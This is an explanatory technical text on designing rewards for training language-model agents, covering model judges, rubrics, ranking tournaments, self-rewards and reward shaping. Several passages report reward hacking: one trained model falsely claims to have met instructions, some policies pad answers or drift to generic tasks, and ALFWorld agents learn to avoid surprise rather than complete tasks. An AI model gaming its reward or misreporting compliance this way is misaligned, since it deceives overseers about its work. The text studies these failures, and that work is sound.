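Alibaba's Tongyi Lab released AgentEvolver in November 2025 for environments that come with tools but no tasks or rewards. It invents tasks and provides a model judge, which Zhai, Tao and colleagues (2025) explicitly describe as a fallback. Developers whose environment has its own reward can use that instead.

A model first explores the tools with a lot of randomness, broadly and then in more depth. The system then turns the record of this exploration into a task that a user might plausibly request. Since the exploration has already found a way to do the task, the system can also extract a reference solution. It runs this solution in the environment and discards the task if the solution fails.

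The judge compares each of the policy's attempts with the reference solution and looks for every essential step or an equivalent. It also follows two grading principles:

- An attempt with irrelevant, repeated or made-up steps gets zero unless there is a clear reason for them.
- Other attempts get a score on a continuous scale. Correct ones fall in a high range and incorrect ones in a low range, and the exact score depends on efficiency and on mistakes along the way.

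These principles discourage aimless behaviour, but they can also penalise successful attempts. Suppose a group of eight attempts has three correct ones that score 0.9, four incorrect ones that score 0.2, and one that is correct but scores 0 because it opened an unrelated folder. The first three get an advantage of about +1.27 and the four incorrect ones get −0.65. The eighth gets −1.20, so training discourages it more than the incorrect attempts.

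The judge is Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model than the policies, which were Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The judge is external, although the names of AgentEvolver's components include "self". Zhai and colleagues tested the trained policies on AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps, and on the multi-turn part of BFCL v3, a test of tool use. Programs, not the judge, scored both tests. The table gives the average success rate over eight attempts.

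| Training | 7B, AppWorld | 7B, BFCL | 14B, AppWorld | 14B, BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 29.8% | 18.0% | 41.6% |
| The benchmarks' own tasks | 16.1% | 58.8% | 46.1% | 68.6% |
| Invented tasks with the judge | 23.2% | 49.0% | 44.3% | 60.3% |
| Both kinds of task | 21.8% | 65.3% | 48.4% | 73.0% |

The fallback produced large gains without human-written tasks. On AppWorld, training with it worked about as well as training on the benchmark's own tasks for the larger policy and better for the smaller one. On BFCL, it trailed by 8 to 10 points. These comparisons change both the tasks and the source of the reward, so they don't isolate the judge's contribution. The full system, which also reuses lessons from earlier attempts and has another model label each step as good or bad, brought the larger policy to 48.7% on AppWorld and 66.5% on BFCL.

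A separate experiment kept the invented tasks and changed only the judge. With a simple judge, the policy hardly improved. Adding the two principles helped considerably, and adding the reference solutions brought the policy's performance close to that of one trained on human-made tasks. This suggests the reference matters more than the judge's general ability. The reference shows what worked in this environment, which the judge could not otherwise determine.

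A reference can still be wrong, because running it shows only that the steps are possible, not that they do what the task asks. The comparison also covers only steps, so an agent might perform every essential step and still leave one wrong value in the final state. A database check like the one in ThinkingBox would catch that error.

### How accurate the judges are

*OpenComputer* (May 2026), a collection of software environments, provides the most direct comparison between state checks and model judges. People assessed completed attempts at 120 tasks. A program that inspected the application's state matched their verdicts on 113 tasks, and a language-model judge matched them on 95. Both used the same checklist for each task. The judge did worst where the screen looked nearly right or where most of the work took place in a terminal, of which it saw only a small part.

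The gap was much smaller on single checklist items, with 97.3% agreement for the program and 92.2% for the judge. The gap grows for whole tasks because each verdict combines several items. If a task has three items and the judge's errors are independent, the judge gets all three right 78% of the time.

This makes agreement on single criteria a poor guide to reward accuracy. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, GPT 5.6-Terra agreed with people on 90.5% of 4,390 decisions across 245 attempts, or about 18 decisions per attempt. If its errors were independent, the judge would get all 18 right in only 17% of attempts. Errors tend to cluster, so the real figure is probably much higher, but the 90.5% still doesn't measure how often the final verdict is right.

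Judges do better when they are given the right evidence. *MultiVerse* (2026), a tool-use benchmark, gave them a list of the agent's changes to the database along with those of a reference solution. The majority of three verdicts matched human reviewers in 97.5% of cases. For the agent's final messages to users, agreement was 92%. The reviewers could see one of the judge's verdicts and its explanation while reviewing, which may have made them more likely to agree.

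A checking program written by a model isn't automatically safer. It reads the exact state, but it helps only if the model chose the right part of the state to check. *SCALECUA* (2026) generated both tasks and programs to score them, and human experts agreed with the programs on 82.5% of 160 attempts. Agreement was 78% on ordinary desktop tasks.

*AJ-Bench*, from April 2026, measures how much judges gain from using tools themselves. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, collected 516 attempts at 155 tasks in web search, data systems and office software. The attempts came from a range of other agents. Each judge's F1 score combines the share of its acceptances that were right with the share of successes it accepted:

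| Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.0% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1% | Not tested |

Tools raised the scores of both models that had them by about 13 points. The gain for GPT-5 mini ranged from 1.8 points on one kind of database task to 31.2 on presentations, where the record leaves out much of what the slides look like. More interactions improved the verdicts, but more reasoning did not reliably do so. A strong model without tools still beat a weaker one with them.

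These scores are less impressive than they may seem, because a judge that accepts every attempt gets an F1 of 67% when half the attempts are successful. About half the attempts at the data-system tasks in *AJ-Bench* are successful, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools scored 72.7% on the database tasks.

### When few attempts succeed

Real training rarely has an even mix of successes and failures, especially early on. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of its attempts, and the judge is right 90% of the time on both successes and failures. Out of 100 attempts, 10 succeed and the judge rewards 9 of them. The other 90 fail, and it rewards 9 of those too, so half of the rewarded attempts are failures.

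Good judges often have an accuracy of around 90%. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, for example, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that WebJudge, which they used to sort attempts when building training data, agreed with people 90% of the time. But if 90% of attempts fail, a judge that rejects every attempt is also right 90% of the time, and it provides no training signal.

In tests by Dai and colleagues, one agent succeeded in only 7.9% of attempts. WebRL, an earlier judging method, had an accuracy of 93.0% on these attempts but an F1 of 20%. Together, these figures imply that it recognised only about one success in eight. ProRe's accuracy was only 3.5 percentage points higher, but it recognised about half of the successes.

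Group-relative training makes false acceptances more damaging when successes are rare. With a 10% success rate, all eight attempts fail in 43% of groups. A checker would give them all 0, and the group would have no effect on training. The judge in the example wrongly accepts at least one attempt in 57% of those groups, so in about a quarter of all groups, training reinforces only failures.

As with weak tests, training can still help if the errors are random, because a successful attempt is nine times as likely as a failed one to earn the reward. Errors are more dangerous when the accepted failures share a feature, such as a convincing last screen, because the policy can learn to produce that feature.

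### Correcting for known errors

If a developer knows how often the judge errs, they can adjust the rewards so that they are right on average. Let FP be the share of failed attempts that the judge accepts and FN the share of successful attempts that it rejects. A failure then earns an average reward of FP, and a success earns 1 − FN. The correction moves these averages to 0 and 1:

corrected reward = (r − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

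The denominator is the quantity J from *Rate or Fate?*, the share of successful attempts that earn the reward minus the share of failed ones that do. With both error rates at 10%, a reward of 1 becomes 1.125 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.125. Successful attempts then average 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1, and failed ones average 0. But the correction doesn't identify the judge's mistakes, so the nine failures that the judge accepted now get 1.125 each.

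Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, applied this to agents on three operating systems. The policy was UI-TARS, and the judge was a different model, Qwen2-VL-7B, which saw only the instruction and the final screenshot. They set aside a third of their 7,560 tasks to estimate the judge's error rates from attempts with known outcomes. They then trained the policy with PPO, an older algorithm that compares rewards with a second network's predictions. The table shows success rates on three benchmarks, one per operating system:

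| Training | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One policy for all systems, original rewards | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One policy for all systems, corrected rewards | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| One policy per system, original rewards | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| One policy per system, corrected rewards | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

The corrected rewards did better in every comparison. They added 5.1 points on average with a separate policy for each system, and 1.6 with a single policy.

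Surprisingly, the correction helped more with separate policies. Each had a single pair of error rates, so the correction only shifted and stretched its rewards. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that, in expectation, this makes no difference to this family of algorithms, although it can affect stability in practice. On Linux, their figures imply that the judge rejected 52% of successes and accepted 25% of failures, which gives a J of about 0.23. The correction therefore made the difference in reward between a good and a bad verdict more than four times as large. Some of the gain may come from this larger scale, which can act like a higher learning rate, or from chance variation between runs.

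In GRPO, the correction has no effect at all if the error rates are constant and J is positive. Subtracting FP from every reward also lowers the mean by FP, and dividing every reward by J also divides the standard deviation by J:

((r − FP)/J − (mean − FP)/J) / (standard deviation/J) = (r − mean) / standard deviation

If the judge accepts two of eight attempts, GRPO gives those two an advantage of +1.73 and the other six −0.58, with or without the correction. Estimating separate error rates for each task wouldn't help either, because all attempts in a group are at the same task. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the correction divides every advantage by J. If J is constant and below 1, this only makes the updates larger.

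The correction affects training with GRPO only if error rates differ between attempts in the same group. They could differ if the judge found a saved file for some attempts but had only a screenshot for others. Suppose the judge has a false positive rate of 2% and a false negative rate of 5% with the file, but 25% and 20% with only the screenshot. An accepted attempt then gets a corrected reward of 1.05 with the file and 1.36 with only the screenshot. These rewards are right on average, but the largest goes to the attempt with the weakest evidence. A developer with plenty of attempts would probably do better to leave the screenshot-only attempt out of the group or have the judge open the file.

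## Making an open-ended task checkable in part

A judge that can open files and databases can check whether an agent moved a note or booked a room, but it can't look up whether a holiday plan is good. A developer can still have programs check the parts of such a task that follow rules and use a judge only for the rest. The developer can also replace "How good is this?" with a narrower question that a model can answer more reliably.

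### A travel plan in two parts

Suppose a user asks an agent to plan a relaxed trip to Hangzhou with elderly parents who love history, from Saturday 9 May to Monday 11 May, for at most 6,000 yuan. To grade the plan, the developer first turns the request into a rubric of yes-or-no criteria:

| Criterion | Decided by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Everything happens between arrival on 9 May and departure on 11 May | Program | Times in the plan, train timetable |
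| The trip costs at most 6,000 yuan | Program | Ticket and hotel prices from a search tool |
| Each sight is open at the planned time | Program | Opening hours from a map service |
| There is enough time to get from each stop to the next | Program | Travel times from a route planner |
| The pace suits elderly travellers | Judge | The whole plan |
| The sights suit people who love history | Judge | The whole plan |

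The programs need facts from outside the plan, because if the budget check only added up the prices the agent wrote down, the agent could meet any budget by understating them. The four checks also miss most of what makes a trip worthwhile, since a plan with one museum visit and two empty days would pass them all.

The plan is ordinary prose, so a model still has to find the dates and prices in it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of extraction to train models that answer questions about images. For each checkable criterion, a language model extracts a value from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct value. The extractor never sees the correct value, so it can't copy it by mistake. It also has to return a value rather than an opinion, because a program can check "hotel: 900 yuan" against a price list but could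 only repeat the model's judgment if given "within budget: yes". A judge grades the criteria that no program can decide. Depending on the training data, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the full method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 benchmarks than one trained with ordinary RLVR.

### Who writes the criteria

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) had six specialists write the rubrics for the test questions on travel and research in *ARISE-RL*. Each criterion had to make a single claim that a grader could verify on its own. Having specialists write rubrics is too slow for thousands of training tasks, so a model usually writes those.

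One common method shows the model a good and a bad answer and asks what separates them. The resulting rubric can miss anything the two answers have in common. If both are travel plans that visit museums on days when they are open, the rubric may leave out opening hours. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, instead trained a small model to write criteria from the request alone. On instruction-following prompts, its rubrics included only 47.2% of the criteria that experts had written, and 48.3% of its own criteria matched one of theirs. Among rival models trained on contrasting answers, the best scores on these two measures were 43.8% and 31.9%.

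Liu and Wang then trained the rubric writer further, rewarding it when its rubric led a judge to score the preferred answer in a pair above the rejected one. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 68.1% to 69.1%, but the rubrics now included only 39.2% of the experts' criteria. The rubric writer had replaced explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, with general qualities such as accuracy. A yes-or-no rule often leaves two answers tied, and the rubric writer got no reward for ties, so it learned to prefer graded qualities that would separate the answers.

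### Adding up the scores

The simplest reward is a weighted average, where b is 1 if the attempt meets a criterion and 0 otherwise, and w is the criterion's weight:

r = Σ w·b / Σ w

Zhang and colleagues add a bonus for a complete success. Their reward is 0.8 times the share of criteria met, plus 0.2 if the attempt meets all of them. Yu and colleagues divide criteria into essential and additional ones, and failing an essential criterion makes the whole reward 0. Liu and Wang count the hard rules that an answer meets and use graded principles, each scored from 0 to 100, only to break ties:

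r = (hard rules met) + (sum of principle scores) / (101 × number of principles)

The second term is always below 1, so quality can never make up for a broken rule.

Suppose plan A is excellent but visits a museum on Monday, when it is closed. Plan B passes all four program checks, but the judge finds it tiring and dull. The judge gives A 90 out of 100 on both of its criteria and B 40 on both, which count as passes for A and failures for B under the yes-or-no rules. With equal weights, the rewards are:

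| Way of adding up | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Average with a completion bonus | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Essential criteria as a gate | 0 | 0.67 |
| Hard rules first, then principles | 3.89 | 4.40 |

The first two rules push the policy towards A and the last two towards B. Many travellers would rather have A and move the museum visit to Sunday. If A instead made them miss the last train home, they might well choose B. The developer has to judge which mistakes matter more before training starts, and that judgment then applies to every plan.

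A strict gate can also remove the training signal. If each of the four program checks passes half the time, independently of the others, only 6% of plans pass all four. About 60% of groups of eight then contain no passing plan, so every attempt in those groups gets 0.

Jin and colleagues avoid part of this problem in training a model to write web applications. An application with an invalid format or broken source code gets 0, one that would fail when run gets 0.1, and any other gets between 0.2 and 1 according to its rubric. The grader infers from an application's code how it would behave. They also use the failed criteria to locate faults. In attempts with below-average rewards, code that the grader links directly to a fault gets three times the usual weight in the update. The trained model passed 41.25% of tasks on a test of web applications, 14.4 percentage points more than before reinforcement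 learning.

### Systems that write their own tasks and rubrics

Training with rubrics also requires tasks to apply them to. ARISE-RL and SCOPE both train one model to write tasks and another to solve them, but they use very different judges.

In ARISE-RL, the task writer must call the relevant tools before it writes a criterion that depends on them, so it can't base a travel task on a train that doesn't exist. It also writes the rubric. The solver then attempts each task eight times, and the task writer's reward depends on c, the number of attempts that score at least 0.9:

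reward = 1 + 2 × (1 − |c − 4| / 4)

The task writer gets a reward of 3 for a task that the solver completes four times out of eight, and 1 for a task that the solver always or never completes. It gets 0 if it skips the tools or uses the wrong format. The task writer therefore learns to produce tasks of medium difficulty.

ARISE-RL relies on an external model, GPT-5.2, for all its judging, although Zhang and colleagues call it a self-evolution framework. In a sample of 50 responses from each area, GPT-5.2's judgments agreed with people's 82.3% of the time for research and 77.9% for travel.

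After three rounds, Qwen3.5-9B's travel pass rate had risen from 47.0% to 59.9%, and its score on research reports from 73.5% to 78.1%. GPT-5.2 graded both the training and these tests, so some of the improvement may be specific to how it grades. Training also supplemented the rubric rewards with advice that GPT-5.2 wrote based on earlier attempts, and the policy tried again with that advice. If the advice raised the average reward enough, the trainer taught the policy to act the same way without it. When Zhang and colleagues left this step out, the travel pass rate reached only 51.8%, and the research score fell to 71.6%, below the untrained model's.

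*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses no stronger model in training. The task writer reads a Wikipedia article and writes a question or a summary, planning or writing task based on it. The solver gets the task without the article and has to search for what it needs. A frozen copy of the original model writes the rubric from the article and grades the solver's answers.

The grader is a self-judge, but it has evidence that the policy lacks. If the model would date a bridge's opening to 1932 but the article gives 1937, the rubric can contain the correct date. The reward then depends less on the model's own recall than it would if the judge had only the answer.

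Kwan and colleagues compared SCOPE with training on about 9,000 prompts from existing datasets. GPT-5.4 mini, which had no part in training, graded the models on eight open-ended benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | SCOPE | Existing prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 38.5 | 39.0 |

OLMo's improvement is reassuring because earlier OLMo models mostly did not benefit from random rewards. Some of the gain probably comes from learning the search format, which the models had not mastered before the first round.

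Writing the rubric required a more capable model than applying it did. In one round of training, Kwan and colleagues varied the grader's size from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the average score changed by only 0.7 points. Using a 4-billion-parameter model instead of an 8-billion-parameter one to write the rubrics lowered the score by 2.8 points. The smaller model often left out specific facts from the article, so almost any answer on the right topic could pass. However, the round had only 20 training steps, which gave the policy little time to discover which flaws a weak grader misses.

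### How agents exploit a rubric

Longer answers have more chances to satisfy a criterion, and judges tend to score them higher, so SCOPE reduces the reward for answers beyond a set length. Without this penalty, Qwen3-8B shortened its reasoning to make room for longer answers, and by the third round its average score had fallen to 32.8, below its starting score. The task writer also exploited its reward when Kwan and colleagues removed the check that each task was about its article. It drifted towards generic tasks that reliably received middling scores, and the solver's final score was 37.4. Neither problem was obvious after two rounds.

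A policy can also simply claim that it has met the criteria. Liu and Wang trained a Qwen model with rewards from an earlier rubric system, Rubric-ARM, whose judge only reads the answers. Of the model's 541 answers on an instruction-following test, 56 explicitly claimed to comply with the instructions, compared with one before training. Under strict checking, the share of prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. This decline did not show in its score on a test of general chat quality, which rose by 9.1 points, or 2.5 after a correction for style.

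Liu and Wang's judge can run short Python programs. In one test, a user asked for a college recommendation containing the letter p at least 15 times. One answer had 16 p's and the other had 13. The judge with Python counted them correctly in all six runs, while the Rubric-ARM judge chose the wrong answer every time. At most two answers from policies trained with the Python judge contained a claim of compliance.

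A program protects only the criteria it checks. Our travel agent could still write that its "gentle itinerary is ideal for older visitors", and the judge might accept that claim. A more specific criterion, such as no more than two hours of walking a day, would let the route planner check part of the claim, but it would also replace the user's idea of a relaxed day with the developer's.

### Ranking attempts against each other

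As a policy improves, its attempts become more alike and harder for a judge to tell apart. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that scores for similar attempts often fell in a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and that the score for a single attempt varied almost as much when the judge graded it again. Suppose two plans deserve 0.86 and 0.84, and the random error in each score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02. The judge will then put the plans in the wrong order about 24% of the time. GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so these errors produce advantages of the usual size.

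ArenaRL replaces the scores with a tournament. With a group of eight, it works like this:

1. The policy makes one attempt by always choosing its most likely next word, and seven with some randomness.
2. The judge compares each of the seven with the first attempt, and the results give all eight a provisional ranking, or seeding.
3. The attempts enter a knockout bracket that pairs the strongest seed with the weakest, so that two good attempts are unlikely to meet early.
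4. The final ranking depends on how far each attempt gets. Average scores from earlier matches separate attempts that go out in the same round.

In each match, the judge reads the reasoning, tool calls and answers of both attempts and scores them against a rubric. It then repeats this with the attempts in the opposite order and adds each attempt's two scores. The tournament takes 14 matches instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair.

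The trainer then gives the attempt in place k, counting from 0, a reward of

r = 1 − k / (N − 1)

where N is the size of the group. With eight attempts, the advantages are always +1.53, +1.09, +0.65 and +0.22 for the top half and the same values with a minus sign for the bottom half. No group is silent, even if all eight plans are equally good. But if all eight exceed the budget, the best of them still gets +1.53. Like SERL's pairwise comparisons, a ranking shows which attempt is better and not whether any is good enough, so a budget check has to come from elsewhere.

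Zhang and colleagues tested several formats on travel planning and measured how often two outside judges preferred the trained model's plans to reference plans from strong commercial models. The seeded knockout reached a win rate of 32.5%, close to the 32.9% from comparing every pair. A double-elimination tournament with random pairings and the same number of matches reached 30.2%. In the main comparison, ArenaRL raised the win rate from 16.4% to 41.8%, while GRPO with ordinary scores left it at 16.4%.

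This comparison overstates the benefit of ranking. Both judges used the same rubric, but the one giving ordinary scores read only the final answer, so part of the gain may come from the ranking judge also reading the reasoning and tool calls. Ranking probably helps by itself, though, because in writing tasks, where there were no tool calls to read, ArenaRL still averaged 80.3 against 73.6 for GRPO.

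On research tasks, many models ran out of space before they finished. The model trained with ArenaRL produced a valid answer 99% of the time, compared with 32% before reinforcement learning and 17% when trained with GRPO. Among valid answers, its win rate was 64.3%, compared with 25.2% for the GRPO model.

### A game with a known answer

A tournament still relies on a judge whose verdicts nobody checks. SpyRL, the method in *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), gives the judges a question with a known answer. It is based on the party game "Who Is the Spy?".

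Five players, all controlled by the model in training, receive the same task, such as summarising a government report. A program secretly makes one of them the spy and hides a continuous 20% of the spy's copy of the report. All five write a summary, then each player reads the summaries and votes for the one it thinks the spy wrote. A correct vote earns 1 and a wrong vote earns 0. The program can check the votes because it chose the spy.

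The votes also determine the rewards for the summaries. Let m be the number of votes for the spy, c the average number for the other four players, and v the number for one of those four. Then

spy's reward = −β(m − c)

other player's reward = (β/4)(m − c) − λ(v − c)

where β and λ set the strength of the two effects. Suppose the spy gets three votes, one other player gets two, and both settings are 1. The average c is 0.5, so the spy's reward is −2.5. The wrongly suspected player gets −0.875, and the other three get +1.125 each. The trainer then adjusts for each role's usual reward, because the spy has the harder job. Without this adjustment, training on mathematics left the model worse than before.

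A program can verify whether a player named the right spy, but a summary's reward depends on the players' judgment, because they vote for whomever they suspect, rightly or wrongly. Wang and colleagues label the writers' rewards "non-verifiable" in their description of the algorithm. The game uses questions with checkable answers to train a judge, whose votes then train the writer.

Wang and colleagues report win rates of 75.4% for summarisation and 77.3% for creative writing with Qwen3-8B. These figures match the averages of GPT-4o's comparisons between the trained and untrained models, so 50% would mean no improvement. Ten doctoral students also ranked stories from the 4-billion-parameter version, and preferred the trained model to the untrained one on 80% of prompts from one collection and 85% from another.

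SpyRL did about as well as training on rubric scores from a strong external judge. Against a model trained on GPT-4o's rubric scores, its stories won 48.9% and 48.2% of comparisons on the two collections. They did better on novelty and emotion but worse on coherence and consistency. SpyRL also avoided the cost of GPT-4o judging, which was about $900.

In 100 games, summaries and stories that attracted more votes generally ranked lower with GPT-4o. Some agreement is to be expected, because the voters look for the spy by asking whose work is worst. But some of the things that make voters suspicious don't make the work worse. A good writer might leave out a minor chapter to keep a summary short, and be mistaken for the player who never received that chapter. In fiction, a spy who has to invent the missing part of a prompt may write the better story.

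The reverse problem is more serious, because a fault that every player shares attracts no particular suspicion. If the game used our travel request and the spy weren't told that the parents are elderly, a plan full of steep walks would give the spy away, and it would also be a worse plan. But if all five players scheduled the museum for Monday, nobody would lose a vote over it. The game measures whether an agent used the information it received, which is only part of doing the task well.

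Hiding the information does seem to help. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, its score on MATH-500 rose from 68.2% to 79.5% with the full game but only to 71.6% without a spy. They did not report the same experiment for summaries or stories.

### Testing the checks before use

If a developer has to write opening-hours and budget checks for every request, partial checking saves little work. A model can write the checks instead, but it makes mistakes. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests each set of checks on examples before an agent uses it.

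Three reviewer models draft the requirements from the task alone, then revise them after reading a few initial attempts. Another model turns each requirement into a check, as code or as a judgment on specific evidence. The output of each check has to include what it found. In one example, the completion rate is 92% in a weekly report but 78% in the source data, so the check returns both numbers and a failure.

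The system then tests its own checks with three kinds of case. Control cases should pass, error cases contain a deliberate mistake, and boundary cases are near misses. For the travel plan, a control case might schedule the museum visit for Sunday morning, and an error case might schedule it for Monday. A boundary case might schedule arrival for 16:45, which is before the museum closes at 17:00 but after last admission at 16:30. A check based only on closing times would wrongly accept that plan.

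When a check fails, the system proposes a repair and accepts it only if the new version fixes at least one failure, still gets every earlier success right and leaves no case undecided. It then freezes the checks while the agent works, so the agent can't improve its result by changing them.

The labels for these cases still depend on the judgment of language models. It helps that these models are not given the checks or the expected answers, but Feng and colleagues did not measure how often the labels are right. The rule for repairs protects wrong labels as much as correct ones. If no reviewer mentions last admission times, the system may never test for them.

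On two collections of office and agent tasks, the finished checks did not reverse the benchmark graders' ordering for 82.3% of pairs of attempts in the first and 80.5% in the second. Some of those attempts may already have influenced the checks, so the figures may be lower for new work. When Feng and colleagues used the checks to revise an agent's output and choose among candidates, the share of tasks that passed in all three runs rose from 45.0% to 54.0% on the first collection and from 78.4% to 83.7% on the second. Always using the revised version gave higher shares, 56.0% and 87.5%, but choosing among candidates gave better average scores. The process makes many more model calls than a single attempt, and Feng and colleagues did not compare it with using the same number of calls for extra attempts.

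The paper describes reinforcement learning as a possible use of the checks but does not test it, and the model's weights never changed. Training would be a much harder test of the checks, because a policy would have thousands of attempts, rather than a few revisions, to find a flaw in one. The developer would also have to combine the separate verdicts into a single number, which brings back the choice between plan A and plan B.

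## Combining a rule-based reward with a self-reward

Developers seldom have to choose one kind of reward for a whole training run. Some of their tasks have a checker and others don't, and even a good checker misses qualities that people care about. Let c be the checker's result for an attempt (1 or 0), s the score the policy gives its own attempt (between 0 and 1), and w a small weight such as 0.1. There are four main ways to combine the two:

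| Design | Reward |
|---|---|
| Choosing by task | c if the task has a checker, otherwise s |
| Gating | c × (1 + w·s) |
| Adding | c + w·s |
| Crediting steps | w × (score of the step) after each step, plus c at the end |

### Choosing, gating and adding

One option is to use the checker on every task where it works and the self-reward on the rest. Group-relative training compares only attempts at the same task, so the two rewards don't need a common scale. But self-judged tasks can have more influence than their number suggests, because a group changes the policy only when its scores differ. A judge's scores nearly always differ a little, while a checker often gives every attempt the same result. If half the tasks have a checker and 40% of their groups have identical results, five out of eight groups that change the policy are self-judged. Both kinds of task train the same model, so a habit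 that the self-judge rewards, such as padding, may also appear in checkable work.

With gating, the policy gets no reward for a failed attempt, even if it rates that attempt highly. If w is 0.1, a passing attempt receives between 1 and 1.1 and a failing one receives 0. The self-reward only ranks attempts that pass, for example by favouring cleaner code. It doesn't help on tasks the policy never solves, because every attempt at them receives 0.

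Adding the self-reward does provide a signal on those tasks, and the small weight seems to make it safe, since no self-score can lift a failure above a success. However, the standard GRPO formula cancels the weight when every attempt fails. Take four failed attempts with self-scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. At a weight of 0.1, their rewards are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.022. The advantages are therefore about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. A weight of 0.001 would make the rewards a hundred times smaller, but also the standard deviation, so the advantages would be the same:

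(w·s − w·mean) / (w·standard deviation) = (s − mean) / standard deviation

Here are the advantages of the same four attempts, in order, for three possible results from the checker:

| Checker's results | Adding, w = 0.1 | Gating, w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All fail | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Only the first passes | +1.73, −0.63, −0.58, −0.53 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| All pass | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |

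The weight works as intended only when the checker's results differ within a group. Gating removes the problem for groups where every attempt fails, but not for groups where every attempt passes. In those groups, the self-reward has the same full effect as the efficiency bonus described earlier. This is usually less dangerous than when all attempts fail, because the policy is learning from attempts that work.

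On hard tasks, it is common for every attempt in a group to fail. A policy that succeeds in 10% of its attempts will fail every attempt in 66% of groups of four. An added self-reward would determine most of the updates on these tasks, where self-judges tend to overrate wrong answers most.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how badly a small additional reward can disrupt an agent's training. In the main experiments, Qwen3 models did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. They earned 10 for completing a task and at most 0.1 more over a whole attempt for getting better at predicting what they would observe next. A program checked the predictions, so the extra reward was accurate. Yet all eleven runs that kept both this reward and the usual division by the standard deviation collapsed. In ALFWorld, the agents' predictions became almost perfect while their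 success rate fell to about zero. They seem to have learned to stay where nothing surprising happened.

Reducing the weight did not help. Runs with weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all ended with success rates of 1% or less. Removing only the division brought the agents back to the level of ordinary training, though not above it. The larger models had improved for a while before they collapsed, so early progress doesn't show that an auxiliary reward is safe.

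These runs were an extreme case, because the software normalised the rewards of up to 200 individual steps together. A single step could get an advantage of 7 to 9, whereas the maximum in an ordinary group of four attempts is 1.73. Wang's extra reward also differed from a self-judgment, because it came from a program's check of a prediction. But a self-judgment would go through the same formula and would usually be less accurate than such a check.

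A developer can keep the weight by leaving out the division. The four failed attempts then get advantages between −0.03 and +0.03, compared with +0.72 for the lone success in the table. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) gives another reason to leave it out. When noisy scores are close together, they differ mostly by chance, and the division magnifies those differences. Removing the division improved quality and diversity with a reward model's noisy scores, but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards.

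The other option is to normalise the checker's results and the self-scores separately, then apply the weight and add them. This gives the failed attempts advantages between −0.13 and +0.13. *GDPO* (2026) proposes separate normalisation to address a related problem, where adding rewards first can make different combinations look the same. *BalCapRL* (2026) uses a version of it to train image-captioning models. Neither method makes the self-reward more accurate, so its mistakes still affect training, but only in proportion to its weight.

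### Crediting individual steps

The policy could also score its own steps, much as it marks problematic ones in StraTA, to help show which steps led to the final reward. But the agent might learn to collect bonuses for individual steps. If opening a relevant file earns 0.05 and finishing the task earns 1, opening the file twenty times earns as much as finishing the task.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one kind of step reward avoids this problem. Potential-based shaping gives every state the agent can be in a number called its potential. A step then earns

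γ × (potential after the step) − (potential before the step)

where γ is the discount factor. A natural choice for the potential is the estimated chance of success. The table follows an agent that repairs a bug, with γ = 1 and a reward of 1 for passing the tests. The developer sets the potential to 0 once the attempt is over.

| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
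| Finds the faulty function | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Makes an edit that breaks something else | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Corrects the edit | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.5 |
| Stops, and the tests pass | 0.8 | 0 | 1 − 0.8 = +0.2 |

The total is 0.8, which is the reward of 1 minus the starting potential of 0.2. If the tests had failed, the last step's reward would have been −0.8 and the total would have been −0.2. The difference between success and failure is still 1. An agent gains nothing by going in circles, because returning to an earlier state takes away whatever reward it earned by leaving.

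Shaping therefore changes every policy's expected total reward by the same amount, so the best policies stay the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any step bonus of a different form makes the wrong behaviour optimal in at least one environment.

The proof doesn't require the potential to be accurate. A poor one may slow learning, but it doesn't change which policy is best. However, the potential must depend only on the state, stay fixed during training, and end at the same value in every attempt. A self-reward normally doesn't stay fixed. Wang notes that the theorem did not cover the prediction reward because its potential came from the policy's own predictions and so changed with the policy. A frozen copy of the policy that always gives the same state the same score would meet this condition, even if the scores were inaccurate.

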